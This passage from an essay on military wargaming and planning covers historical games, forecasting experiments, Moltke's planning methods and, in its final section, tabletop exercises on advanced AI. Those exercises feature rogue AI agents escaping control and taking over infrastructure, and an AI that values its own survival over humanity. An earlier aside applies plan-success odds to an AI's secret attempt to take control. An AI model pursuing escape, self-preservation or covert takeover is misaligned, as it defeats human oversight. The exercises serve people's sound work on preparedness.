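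The games predicted the broad course of the war. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic*, they helped produce a plan in which Japan attacked without warning and took the Philippines, and the Americans then fought their way back island by island. But the plan left out unrestricted submarine warfare, carrier task forces and the atomic bomb, which were all major parts of the war.

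Nimitz also said that the students had fought the war "in so many different ways". That variety explains why little surprised him, but playing out many possibilities is different from predicting which one will happen. If students play ten possible Japanese strategies, the real one may well be among them, but no one will know from the games which to prepare for.

The games also influenced the war. Norman Friedman, writing for the Hoover Institution, says that comments on the outcome of the 1933 "Big Game", which lasted a month and ended the year's course, led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the Pacific war plan. The navy carried out the revised plan in 1943–45. William Halsey arrived at the college as a destroyer specialist and left wanting to train as an aviator. He later commanded carriers. According to another Hoover Institution essay, the navy's leaders often dismissed the games,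 which mattered mainly because they educated the officers who fought the war. The war therefore resembled the games partly because players went on to fight as they had learned to.

### Bombing North Vietnam

From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran SIGMA, a series of political and military games about American involvement in Vietnam. In September 1964, some of President Lyndon Johnson's most senior advisers took part in SIGMA II-64, which examined whether bombing North Vietnam would make it stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South.

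Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* that Blue relied on air campaigns in every game they studied, and that the result was a long and costly war. One game director wrote in 1964 that the North could probably absorb any punishment the South could then deliver by air and commando raids, and keep up its pressure. The players in the first game had already concluded that American troops, once sent, would be there "for some time". Johnson began sustained bombing in March 1965, and American combat troops stayed until 1973.

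The games made two senior officials less confident in bombing and escalation: John McCone, the head of the CIA, and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department. Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks after a game had shown that they would not work. According to the Office of the Historian, in October 1964 he sent Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy a long memorandum whose options included a political settlement. But Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the games' results got past McNamara to President Johnson, and according to a CIA history, policymakers ignored outcomes that did not support their enthusiasm for bombing.

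General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, complained that the games gave too little weight to air power. He was wrong about the war, but he had a point about the method, because no table could show how much bombing would break a government's will. The umpires had to use their own judgement to settle the question the game was supposed to test. The Los Angeles Times (1985) describes an official study from the same period that also included a war game on bombing, and whose members had doubted from the start that bombing would work. If the umpires shared such doubts, SIGMA's results added little independent evidence for them. Its value was in making McCone and Ball work through what would follow if the bombing failed.

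The Hoover Institution makes a stronger claim about SIGMA, that the games accurately predicted the dates when the bombing would begin and Marines would land at Da Nang. But a scenario has to contain dates before anyone plays it, so a matching date may be the scenario writer's guess and have nothing to do with what the players did.

### Desert Crossing

In 1999 General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, had a plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army but none for governing Iraq afterwards. He brought together officials from the Defense and State Departments, the National Security Council and the CIA to work on the problem in an exercise called Desert Crossing. The declassified report, summarised in *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006), warned that rival forces might compete for power, that the country could split along religious and ethnic lines, and that Iraqis might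 reject a government that looked weak or subservient to foreigners. Much of this happened after the invasion of 2003.

The event is usually called a wargame, but the Hoover Institution describes it as a three-day seminar at which over 70 participants discussed a draft plan. By Rubel's test, it was closer to a BOGSAT than to a wargame. Its warnings are no less accurate for that, but they are evidence for asking people who know a country, and only weak evidence for wargaming.

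The 1999 wargame also could not show how much extra troops would help in Iraq, because the participants took the 400,000 troops in Zinni's plan as given and never compared them with a smaller force. The plan called for 240,000 more troops than Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved. When the documents came out, Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive told the press that Iraq would have become a failed state even with 400,000 troops, according to CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*.

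Few people acted on the report. Zinni asked the State Department and other agencies to plan for reconstruction, but they were not interested. Shortly before the invasion he told his old headquarters to revisit Desert Crossing, and the reply was "What's that? Never heard of it." General Victor Renuart, who served there at the time, recalled, however, that the planners had considered Desert Crossing's conclusions and rejected them because they wanted a smaller force.

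### Ukraine's counteroffensive

Ukrainian, American and British officers held eight major tabletop games before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. In December 2023, the Washington Post reconstructed the planning in *Miscalculations, Divisions Marked Offensive Planning by U.S., Ukraine*. In the best case simulated, Ukrainian forces reached the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days and cut off the Russian troops in the south. American officers thought Ukraine had enough troops and weapons for a mechanised attack on the Russian lines. American intelligence agencies were less hopeful and put the chance of success at about even.

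The attack began in June. Ukrainian troops were supposed to reach the village of Robotyne on the first day, but they took it only in late August and never reached the sea. Minefields, drones and artillery stopped the armoured columns within days, and the Ukrainians went back to advancing on foot in small groups.

This looks like the clearest failed prediction in the record, but it is hard to judge. The Americans had wanted one concentrated attack in the south in the spring. Ukraine attacked later and on three axes, so it never carried out the plan the officers had gamed. A best-case forecast is also hard to test because it doesn't include the likelihood of that outcome. Still, the games seem to have made the American officers more confident than the intelligence agencies were, and the number of axes had little to do with the early failures in the minefields.

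### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 4 March Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. American officials had wargamed a war with Iran for years. Dennis Ross, an official in the Obama White House, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026) that "every single time, the first thing we focused on was the strait." Other participants recall that in their games Iran repeatedly closed the strait after a major American attack.

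The wargames correctly predicted the closure but were wrong about how Iran would carry it out. The table compares this and other long-held expectations with what happened in the early months of the war. *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* (Ewers and Tabatabai, 2026) reviews these expectations, not all of which came from games.

| Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|
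| Iran would close the strait as a last resort | It did so within days |
| It would use mines, which would stop its own tankers too | It relied mainly on missiles and drones, and its own oil kept moving until an American blockade in April |
| Allied groups such as Hezbollah would strike hard on its behalf | They did much less than analysts expected |
| It would spare Gulf states that stayed out, such as Oman | It struck all six Gulf Arab states on the first day |
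| The government would survive the death of its leaders | It did |

The mistake about mines had consequences. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called closing the strait "economic suicide" for Iran, a claim that made sense only if Iran could not let its own ships through. In June 2025 the admiral who would later command American forces in the region told senators about mine warfare and minesweeping but did not mention drones.

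It is still unclear how wrong the planners were. The White House says that President Donald Trump knew Iran would try to stop shipping, that his administration was prepared for anything Iran did, and that American forces destroyed over 40 minelaying vessels. Those attacks may be one reason Iran laid fewer mines than expected, in which case the forecast was wrong partly because American forces acted on it.

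The rule that Iran closes the strait after a major attack had also failed once. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Iran left the strait open. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who has run several such games, thinks Iran acted differently in 2026 because the Americans were trying to overthrow its government. That is plausible, and if he is right, a game that specifies only "a major attack" leaves out the attacker's aim, which affects whether Iran closes the strait.

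In 2007 the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, used a wargame to estimate the economic effects if no oil came through the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Washington Examiner's *He war gamed an Iranian blockade of the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the foundation forecast that oil would rise from $65 to $150 a barrel and that a million Americans would lose their jobs. The players then devised remedies, including naval forces to keep the strait open, and in the model these brought the price back almost to where it had started.

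In 2026, American warships intercepted nearly everything that Iran fired at them, yet by late June commercial traffic was below a tenth of its normal level. An essay in CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* (2026) attributes the drop to insurers and shipowners, who care less about the missiles a destroyer stops than about the chance that a later one gets through. A wargame that ends when the warships win their battle cannot show this effect unless someone plays the insurers.

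The strait was still in dispute in September. Small Wars Journal's *Hormuz and Gallipoli* (2026) reports that mines were now restricting navigation, that Iran had declared a danger zone that pushed ships into a corridor along its coast, and that the Americans had tried to set up another corridor nearer Oman. The expectation about mines may therefore eventually look more accurate than it did in the spring.

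In 2026 the Americans attacked first, and Iran gained its leverage by frightening merchant ships, not by sinking a fleet. In both respects the conflict differed from Red's strike in Millennium Challenge 2002, which some writers have treated as the real prediction, for example in Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026).

### Playing the roles

Unlike cases like these, experiments with known answers can show how often games are right. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), Kesten Green tested forecasts of six real disputes, including a protest by Dutch artists and a pay dispute in American football. He disguised the disputes and asked participants to pick the actual decision from a short list. One group read the description and used their judgement. A second group consisted of experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice.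 Participants in the third acted out the dispute, each playing someone involved, until they reached a decision, which Green counted as their forecast.

| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |

The role-players were mostly students, so they were no more expert than the others. Green and Scott Armstrong later tested whether people could get the same benefit by imagining the other side's position without acting it out. In *Role Thinking* (2011), they gave nine disputes to students and naval postgraduates and told them to think through each party's position. The students were right 33% of the time and the naval postgraduates 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same disputes were right 60% of the time.

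This is the best evidence that opposing players add something that thinking alone does not. One person imagining both sides has to guess each side's response to the other, and then the reply to that response, while in a role-play the responses come from people who want different things. The evidence supports using a separate Red player. It also supports a stronger claim than Perla and Rubel make, since these games did predict outcomes.

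However, the disputes were short, the parties could talk to each other, and the list of outcomes was small. Role-play might help forecast whether a government will close a strait, but not whether its missiles will hit. The 158 forecasts covered only six disputes, about 26 for each, and researchers who picked six others might have found a larger or smaller advantage.

### The same game many times

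Repeating a wargame measures how much the result varies between groups of players, but not whether the most common result is correct. Suppose that in one crisis 90% of role-plays reach the decision that the real government will make, and in another only 20% do. More runs will make a commander more confident in both cases, but in the second he will be confident in a wrong prediction.

Rubel also warns about adding up results from different games. A large military organisation once gave more weight to findings that recurred across the services' wargames. But the findings were mostly comments by senior experts who attended game after game, so one expert's opinion could count several times. Perla thinks agreement between games can be useful if analysts find out what caused it and whether the cause exists in the real world.

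Luck can distort the result of a single game. In a game at the Naval War College, Red's small force scored five hits in a row and wrecked a much larger Blue fleet. Each hit required a one or a two on a ten-sided die, so the chance of five in a row was 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand. A Blue player complained that they were playing a dice game. Anyone who played only once and looked only at the result would have overestimated Red's fleet.

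Repetition is most useful when the designer changes one thing at a time. Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues did this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), with more than 500 players in over 100 groups. Each group played the leaders of a country in a crisis with another nuclear power. Some groups had a secret cyberweapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable, and the rest faced both conditions or neither. Groups with the weapon were often willing to use it, but learning of their own vulnerability did not make players more likely to fire nuclear weapons first. Players tend to be bolder than leaders with real lives at stake, so these results don't show how likely a nuclear war is, but the comparison between groups is sounder because that boldness affects all of them.

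The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applied a similar method to a whole war. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, describes 24 runs of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing in most runs, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft and suffered tens of thousands of casualties. The designers changed their assumptions between runs, such as whether one type of American missile could hit moving ships. When they assumed it could not, the war was longer and harder. China took the island if the United States stayed out, and American fighters could do little without bases in Japan.

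The 24 runs are not a sample of possible wars, so the share that China lost is not the probability that it would lose. The designers decided how often each assumption appeared. To get a probability, someone has to supply another number. With invented figures, suppose that Blue wins 90% of games in which it has the bases and 20% of those in which it does not. If p is the chance that it gets them, Blue's chance of winning is

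0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 that is 83%, and at p = 0.5 it is 55%. More runs will not reveal p, because it depends on a decision in Tokyo. But the games have shown that influencing that decision is worth a great deal of effort, which a single run could not have shown.

### Imagining makes it likelier

Wargames also affect the judgement of the people who play them. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. He reports in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that they then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win, even though they had learned nothing new about the election.

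How easily people can imagine an event affects how likely they think it is. For *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining the disease made students think they were less likely to catch it.

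Detail can make an event seem more likely, even to professionals. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people at a forecasting conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. But *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports average estimates of 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension.

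None of these experiments used wargamers, who have more reasons than Carroll's participants to update their views. But the risk is probably greater for wargamers, because they spend days playing through one detailed war, and Perla notes that the experience influences people more if they have never been through a real one. A story with five steps, each 80% likely if the ones before it have happened, has a probability of about 33% (0.8⁵), even if every step seemed natural to the players. Players who write down their estimates before the first move can at least see how much the game changed them, and ask which fact they learned would justify the change.

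## Planning to change the plan

A staff that cannot foresee the enemy's moves still has to issue orders. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who headed the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, planned some things to the hour and others hardly at all. Most people know only the half of his view that is usually quoted as "no plan survives contact with the enemy".

Moltke's claim in his 1871 essay "On Strategy" is narrower than the popular version. He wrote that a plan cannot reach "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force", because victory or defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can see past the first battle (Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell's translation, as given on the quotation site WIST). The popular version leaves out "with any certainty", although a plan can turn out right by luck or good judgement. It also leaves out "main", although a skirmish with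 outposts need not upset the plan. Moltke did not mean that commanders should have no plan after the first battle. In a passage in CNAS's *Moltke (the Elder) on Strategy* (2008), he calls strategy "a system of ad hoc expedients", but also the development of an original idea as circumstances change.

### Up to the frontier

The war of 1870 against France shows how far ahead Moltke planned. In *The Franco-German War of 1870-71*, he describes train and march tables that gave every body of troops its starting point, day and hour of departure, meal stops and the station where it would get off. The staff had also chosen the troops' quarters and sites for supply stores. The Prussian king issued the mobilization order on the night of 16 July, and two weeks later 300,000 men stood on the Rhine or beyond it. According to Howard in *War Plans*, Prussia would have needed 33 days to mobilize an adequate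 force in 1858.

Beyond the frontier, Moltke planned much less. His objective was Paris. On the way, the armies were to stay close enough together to fight with superior numbers, attack the French wherever they found them, and push them north, away from their fertile southern provinces. He left everything else for commanders to decide on the spot.

He claims that nobody needed to change the deployment tables, but this seems slightly overstated. When the French moved up to the frontier early, the trains of two German armies stopped at the Rhine and the troops walked the rest of the way.

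### "Planning is everything"

People often pair Moltke's sentence with one from Dwight Eisenhower: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." The Eisenhower Library dates it to a speech he gave as president on 14 November 1957 to the National Defense Executive Reserve, civilians whom the government could call on in an emergency. He said he had heard it long ago in the Army. Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020) found an earlier version, about peacetime plans only, in a 1950 letter in which he credited it to "a very successful soldier" he did not name. WIST (2010) traces another common version, "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", to Richard Nixon's *Six Crises* (1962).

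Eisenhower argued that because an emergency is by definition unexpected, the first step is to throw out the old plans, but that people who have not been planning cannot then start work intelligently. *Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reprints the passage, in which he uses the Army's staff college at Leavenworth as an example. The college trained officers on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne until reformers decided that using French maps was silly and substituted others, including one of Gettysburg. About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

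The story is a good warning that planners cannot tell which details will matter. It does not show that details are worthless, since officers who had studied the French maps would have known the ground. Moltke's railway tables are a clearer counterexample because they were a plan that his army largely carried out.

### Room to change at the river

Armies now have several tools for building change into a plan. All of them would help the Blue brigade at the river, whose tanks will reach the ridge after the noon deadline. Suppose the division wants the ridge because Red's observers there could direct artillery onto a road that Blue's supply trucks will start using at noon.

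That reason belongs in the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is for and what the situation should look like at the end. An infantry commander who knows only that the tanks will take the ridge can do nothing when they are late. If he also knows about the road, he can send a company up the ridge on foot or ask the artillery to blind the observers with smoke.

A mission-type order gives a subordinate a task and its purpose and lets him choose the method. The brigade might order the infantry to hold the far bank by 6.30 so that engineers can build a bridge there. A captain who finds barbed wire at his landing place can row to another without asking permission. But he cannot delay his crossing, because the artillery has only enough smoke shells to last until 5.30.

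This freedom has drawbacks, as the Prussians found at Wörth in Alsace on 6 August 1870. The Crown Prince, who commanded one of the three German armies, had meant to rest his troops that day. When fighting broke out at a river crossing, he sent orders not to bring on a battle. General von Kirchbach's corps was too deeply engaged to stop without obvious disadvantage, so he kept fighting on his own responsibility. The Bavarians on his right obeyed the order and withdrew, just when he needed them to attack the French flank. The Bavarians later returned and the Germans won, but the German side lost over 10,000 men. Because nobody had planned a battle, the German cavalry was still in its quarters in the rear and arrived too late to pursue the French.

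A branch is an alternative that the staff prepares in case the situation changes during an operation. If Red's tanks can fire on the mill, Blue's engineers might build their bridge at an old ferry landing downstream. For this to be a real option, an engineer has to inspect the landing the day before. The Blue tanks also have to wait further back, before the fork where the ferry road leaves the mill road. Waiting there does not delay the crossing, because the tanks cannot cross before 11.

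The fork creates a decision point, a time or place at which the commander must choose based on certain information. The bridge trucks set out at 8 and reach the fork, 15 km along their route, at 8.45. To switch routes after that, they would have to turn round on a narrow road. Red's tanks should reach the mill at 7.30, so the commander has over an hour to learn whether his infantry are holding, provided someone is assigned to tell him.

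A sequel is a plan for what to do after the operation, depending on how it ends. If Blue takes the ridge, it digs in. If it holds only the riverbank at dusk, it brings over more infantry during the night. If Red throws the infantry back, they will need boats to escape, so the brigade should not lend its boats to another unit at 6.30.

The commander also needs a reserve, a force he keeps back for things he has not foreseen. He could hold one of the infantry battalion's four companies on the near bank with its boats, but the other three would then face Red's tanks alone. Once he sends the fourth across, he has to find a new reserve.

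Moltke prepared in the same way in 1870. He kept 60,000 men near Mainz as a reserve. If the French stood behind the Moselle, one German army would hold them in front while another went round south of Metz. If that went badly, the second army would fall back on the third.

### Scripts and policies

A script is a sequence of actions, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, that the planner fixes in advance. A policy, usually written π, assigns an action to each situation s that may arise:

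a = π(s)

In a script for the river, the entry for 8.45 might be "bridge trucks drive on to the mill". A policy for the same moment needs several entries:

| Situation at 8.45 | Action |
|---|---|
| Infantry hold the mill, bridge site out of Red's sight | Trucks drive on to the mill |
| Infantry hold the mill, Red's tanks can fire on the site | Trucks take the ferry road |
| Red has retaken the mill | Trucks halt, boats fetch the infantry |
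| No report | Trucks halt for ten minutes while a scout goes forward |

A script is a policy that depends only on the clock. In theory, the best policy is at least as good as the best script, because a planner can copy the script into every row. In practice, a policy is harder to use, because reports have to arrive, officers have to read the situation in the same way, and someone has to prepare every action in the right-hand column.

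The number of entries can grow quickly. If an operation has five phases, each with three possible results, it can unfold in 3⁵ = 243 ways, and no staff can write 243 plans. If the next action depends only on the phase and the latest result, 15 entries are enough. But earlier events can still matter, as losses and fuel use do, and then the description of the situation has to include them. The table also won't cover events the planners never thought of, and a subordinate who faces one has only the commander's intent to guide him.

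### Ten steps and a second try

Suppose that a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, and that a single failure ends it. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If the commander can retry each failed step once, a step defeats him only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

A failed attempt may also alert the enemy. If each first failure has a 30% chance of exposing and ending the plan, a step succeeds with probability 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.963, and the whole plan with

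0.963¹⁰ ≈ 69%

Exposure matters most for plans that depend on secrecy, such as a raid or an AI system's attempt to take control against people's will. If every failure exposed the plan, the chance would be back at 35%.

If failures do not expose the commander, one spare attempt that he can use on any step raises his chance of success from 35% to 70%, and two raise it to 89%. Two flexible spares are therefore almost as good as a separate backup for each of the ten steps. This is a strong argument for keeping a general reserve, although a spare infantry company cannot replace a bridge.

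All these figures assume independence, which is as doubtful here as it was for the 30 vehicles on a freezing night. A second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. If the riverbank is too soft for a bridge, building it again in the same place will not help. If retries succeed only 50% of the time instead of 90%, the plan's chance of success with one retry per step falls from 90% to 60%.

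One cause can also affect many steps at once. Suppose that one time in five Red has learned of the plan, and each step then has only a 54% chance of success. The rest of the time each has a 99% chance. The average for a step is still 90%, but the results change:

| | Steps independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 35% | 72% |
| One retry per step | 90% | 82% |
| One retry, 30% chance of exposure | 69% | 78% |

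If the failures share a cause, most of them happen when Red knows the plan. The plan without retries does much better than the simple calculation suggests, because a plan that Red has not discovered nearly always works. Retries help less than the calculation suggests, because most of them happen when Red is waiting for them.

A staff that knows only the 90% average cannot tell which column applies. It has to ask what could make several steps fail together and choose alternatives that the same cause would not affect. The ferry landing is a good alternative to the mill if Red's tanks are the problem. But if Red opens the sluices of the reservoir upstream, both sites flood, and Blue would do better to ask to cross on the other brigade's bridge.

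### What nobody can improvise

When a plan will change anyway, some of the effort spent working it out in detail is wasted. A staff gains little from deciding which hill a battalion will attack on the tenth day of a campaign. In his memorandum on invading France, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, Schlieffen predicts that the Dutch will negotiate a treaty and that the Belgian army will withdraw to Antwerp. The Belgians did withdraw there in 1914, but a plan that relies on several such forecasts has the same weakness as one with ten steps and no retries.

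Other details reveal limits that a commander cannot overcome by thinking quickly. Moltke's staff knew that three army corps, about 100,000 men, would have no trains for the first three weeks, so he left them out of the initial deployment. Some preparations take so long that they must begin before they are needed. In a letter of January 1890, which Wilkinson printed in *The Brain of an Army*, Moltke repeated that the plan changes after the first great collision, but added that nobody can improvise a general staff when war breaks out. Only someone who has traced the bridge trucks' route knows that the fork is the last place to redirect them.

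The French army of 1870 tried to do without such work. Moltke writes that the authorities hoped to muddle through ("On se débrouillera"). Their plan depended on crossing the Rhine near Strasbourg and separating the southern German states from the north before Prussia was ready. But the railways could take only 100,000 men to Strasbourg at first, and another 150,000 had to get off at Metz. Regiments left for the frontier without their reservists or full equipment. The reservists crowded into depots whose staff often did not know where the regiments were. Whole corps lacked wagons and hospitals, and staff officers had maps of Germany but none of France.

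When Napoleon III reached Metz, eight days after declaring war, he ordered an advance, but his marshals protested that the army was in no state to make one. The French soon gave up the invasion. This account comes from Moltke, who may have exaggerated some details, since he was describing an enemy he had beaten and, according to the preface to his book, thought published military history was "always dressed for effect". Still, the French had a clear aim and plenty of freedom, and these could not make up for the wagons that nobody had assembled in peacetime.

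His nephew, the younger Moltke, now chief of the general staff, had the opposite problem on 1 August 1914. The German government had misread a vague message from London, and the Kaiser believed he could fight only Russia. He told Moltke to march the whole army east. "The deployment of millions cannot be improvised," Moltke replied, in HistoryNet's account. The arrangements had taken a year, he said, and without them the army would be a disorganized mob with no supplies. Chicago Boyz (2018) quotes the Kaiser's bitter reply, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," and puts the number of scheduled trains at 11,000.

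The uncle might well have refused too, since he had also fixed his deployment to the hour. The nephew's mistake was to have only one deployment ready. The general staff had kept a separate plan for deploying most of the army against Russia, but stopped updating it in 1913. This rigidity did no harm that evening, because Britain had made no such offer. *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (Herwig, 2020) argues that it did not cause the war either, since no government cited a military timetable when it decided to fight. Civilian leaders chose war, and the armies then followed their deployment plans. But if the offer had been real, Germany could not have accepted it without risking the chaos that Moltke described.

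## Wargames about advanced AI

Moltke's staff could learn from Prussia's 1866 deployment when it drew up its railway tables for 1870, but a government preparing for an AI system that escapes human control has no earlier war of that kind to study. Several groups have therefore built games in which people play presidents, company executives and sometimes the AI itself. The organisers usually call these games tabletop exercises, but two of them have opposing players, which makes them wargames too.

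### Turns, dice and scripts

The best-documented game is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to an unstructured exercise that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge tried in July 2017. It was developed as free-form role-play from 2018 and given fixed rules at a workshop in 2019.

Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Each team writes two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort over a technology tree, a chart showing which AI advances depend on others. Teams commit to their moves without seeing each other's, and may keep them secret. A facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and "soft" power.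 The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

If several teams deploy such systems, each team rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one system, 49% with two and 34% with three. The rule makes races dangerous even if nobody cuts corners. It also assumes that a safe system cannot restrain an unsafe one and that the systems fail independently, which they would not if all the companies relied on the same flawed safety method.

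The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a game based on its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the American president, another represented everyone who works on AI safety, and Adler played the AI. At the start, he rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was an AI that would choose its own survival over humanity's good. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and the AI grew more capable at the pace set in the scenario.

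RAND's "Day After" exercises follow a script instead of using opposing teams. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Robot Insurgency, in which participants play the president's senior security advisers for two hours. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin has hijacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

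RAND's European branch, working with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, used the same method for a different crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Senior officials acted as a Cabinet facing cyberattacks by criminals who used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the officials' own government had helped to fund. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download.

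The US Army's exercise was the least like a game. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a seminar about a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy's AI attacks American military networks faster than people can respond. Executives from 14 technology companies each suggested what to do, then took questions from officers and officials.

| Exercise | Participants | What represents the AI | How results are decided | Sessions reported |
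|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Two government teams and two company teams | The technology tree and a safety roll | Facilitator, scores and dice | 43, from September 2020 to July 2024 |
| AI Futures Project | About a dozen people with separate roles | A player | Facilitator and dice | About 25 exercises informed *AI 2027* |
| Robot Insurgency | 11 to 14 people as presidential advisers | The script | The script | 4 in 2025 |
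| RAND in Europe | 15 to 20 officials as a Cabinet | The script | The script | 3 |
| AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 (US Army) | Executives, officers and officials | The script | Discussion only | 1 |

RAND has run many more of these exercises than the table shows. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by a virus that an AI had helped to create. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* gives the total as "hundreds of immersive simulations".

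### Who did it, and who can switch it off

Readers of a written scenario can learn at once that a rogue AI is responsible, but the players in Robot Insurgency had to advise the president before anyone knew. They wanted to prepare for war and forestall a move against Taiwan if China had attacked, but to get China's help locking down networks everywhere if an AI had escaped. They thought it would be very difficult to do both.

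Players in all four runs asked for faster attribution, but advisers also need to decide how sure they have to be. Suppose that there are only two suspects, and that p is the chance that China did it. Mobilising against China when an AI is to blame costs 10 units of harm, and cooperating with China when China is to blame costs 5. Mobilising is then the better choice only if

10 × (1 − p) < 5 × p

which means that p must be above two-thirds. With these invented costs, an adviser who is 60% sure that China did it should still cooperate. The exercise prompts this question but cannot show whether real investigators would find the culprit within a week, because the script supplies the answer.

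Participants looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted to disable dangerous machines, but they did not know which systems were in use across the country, which were most at risk or what infrastructure to unplug first. The government would need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants thought that a shutdown switch would have to be physically built in, since attackers might control the software. Nobody knew how the emergency measures would affect the economy.

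In Europe the obstacle was political, because the government had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Officials also could not independently measure how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on what the developer told them. They lost what influence they had when the downloadable model appeared, because there was no longer one company to pressure.

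Players found it difficult to communicate with the AI, each other and the public. The rogue agents in Robot Insurgency sent no messages and had no known motives, and players wanted an analysis of the AI's psychology before trying to contact it. They also expected to need secure backup channels, since the agents were on the networks officials normally use. The European officials found specific public advice to the organisations most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence.

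### When to act

The European officials spent part of their time debating whether they were facing a national crisis. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on what would count as one, which amounts to setting a decision point. They also found international negotiation too slow to help once the crisis began.

In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* simulation gave its players unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for the situation, and that it seemed impossible to write a plan covering every such threat. Such a plan probably is impossible, but a government can still decide in advance who may order a data centre to disconnect, and on what evidence.

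The Army's difficulty was that people are slow. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads its cyber command, said it was unrealistic to tell defenders to "patch faster" against AI attackers. His staff are now working out how much more freedom AI agents should have in a war than in peacetime. The seminar helped raise that question but could not test an answer, because no AI agent acted in it and so none made a mistake. The Army also plans to buy some existing AI tools suggested during the exercise. It will try them first in two cyber defence units, which should be more informative than the advice of technology executives, who have an obvious interest in such purchases.

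In Intelligence Rising, players often left cooperation until it was too late. Races tended to end in hurried negotiations that satisfied neither government. In the few games with an agreement to slow down, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was not complying. A player answers that question as a party that would gain by cheating, which someone who recommends a treaty in an essay never has to do.

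No team in the 43 games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator had explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Many of the players were already worried about AI safety before they played.

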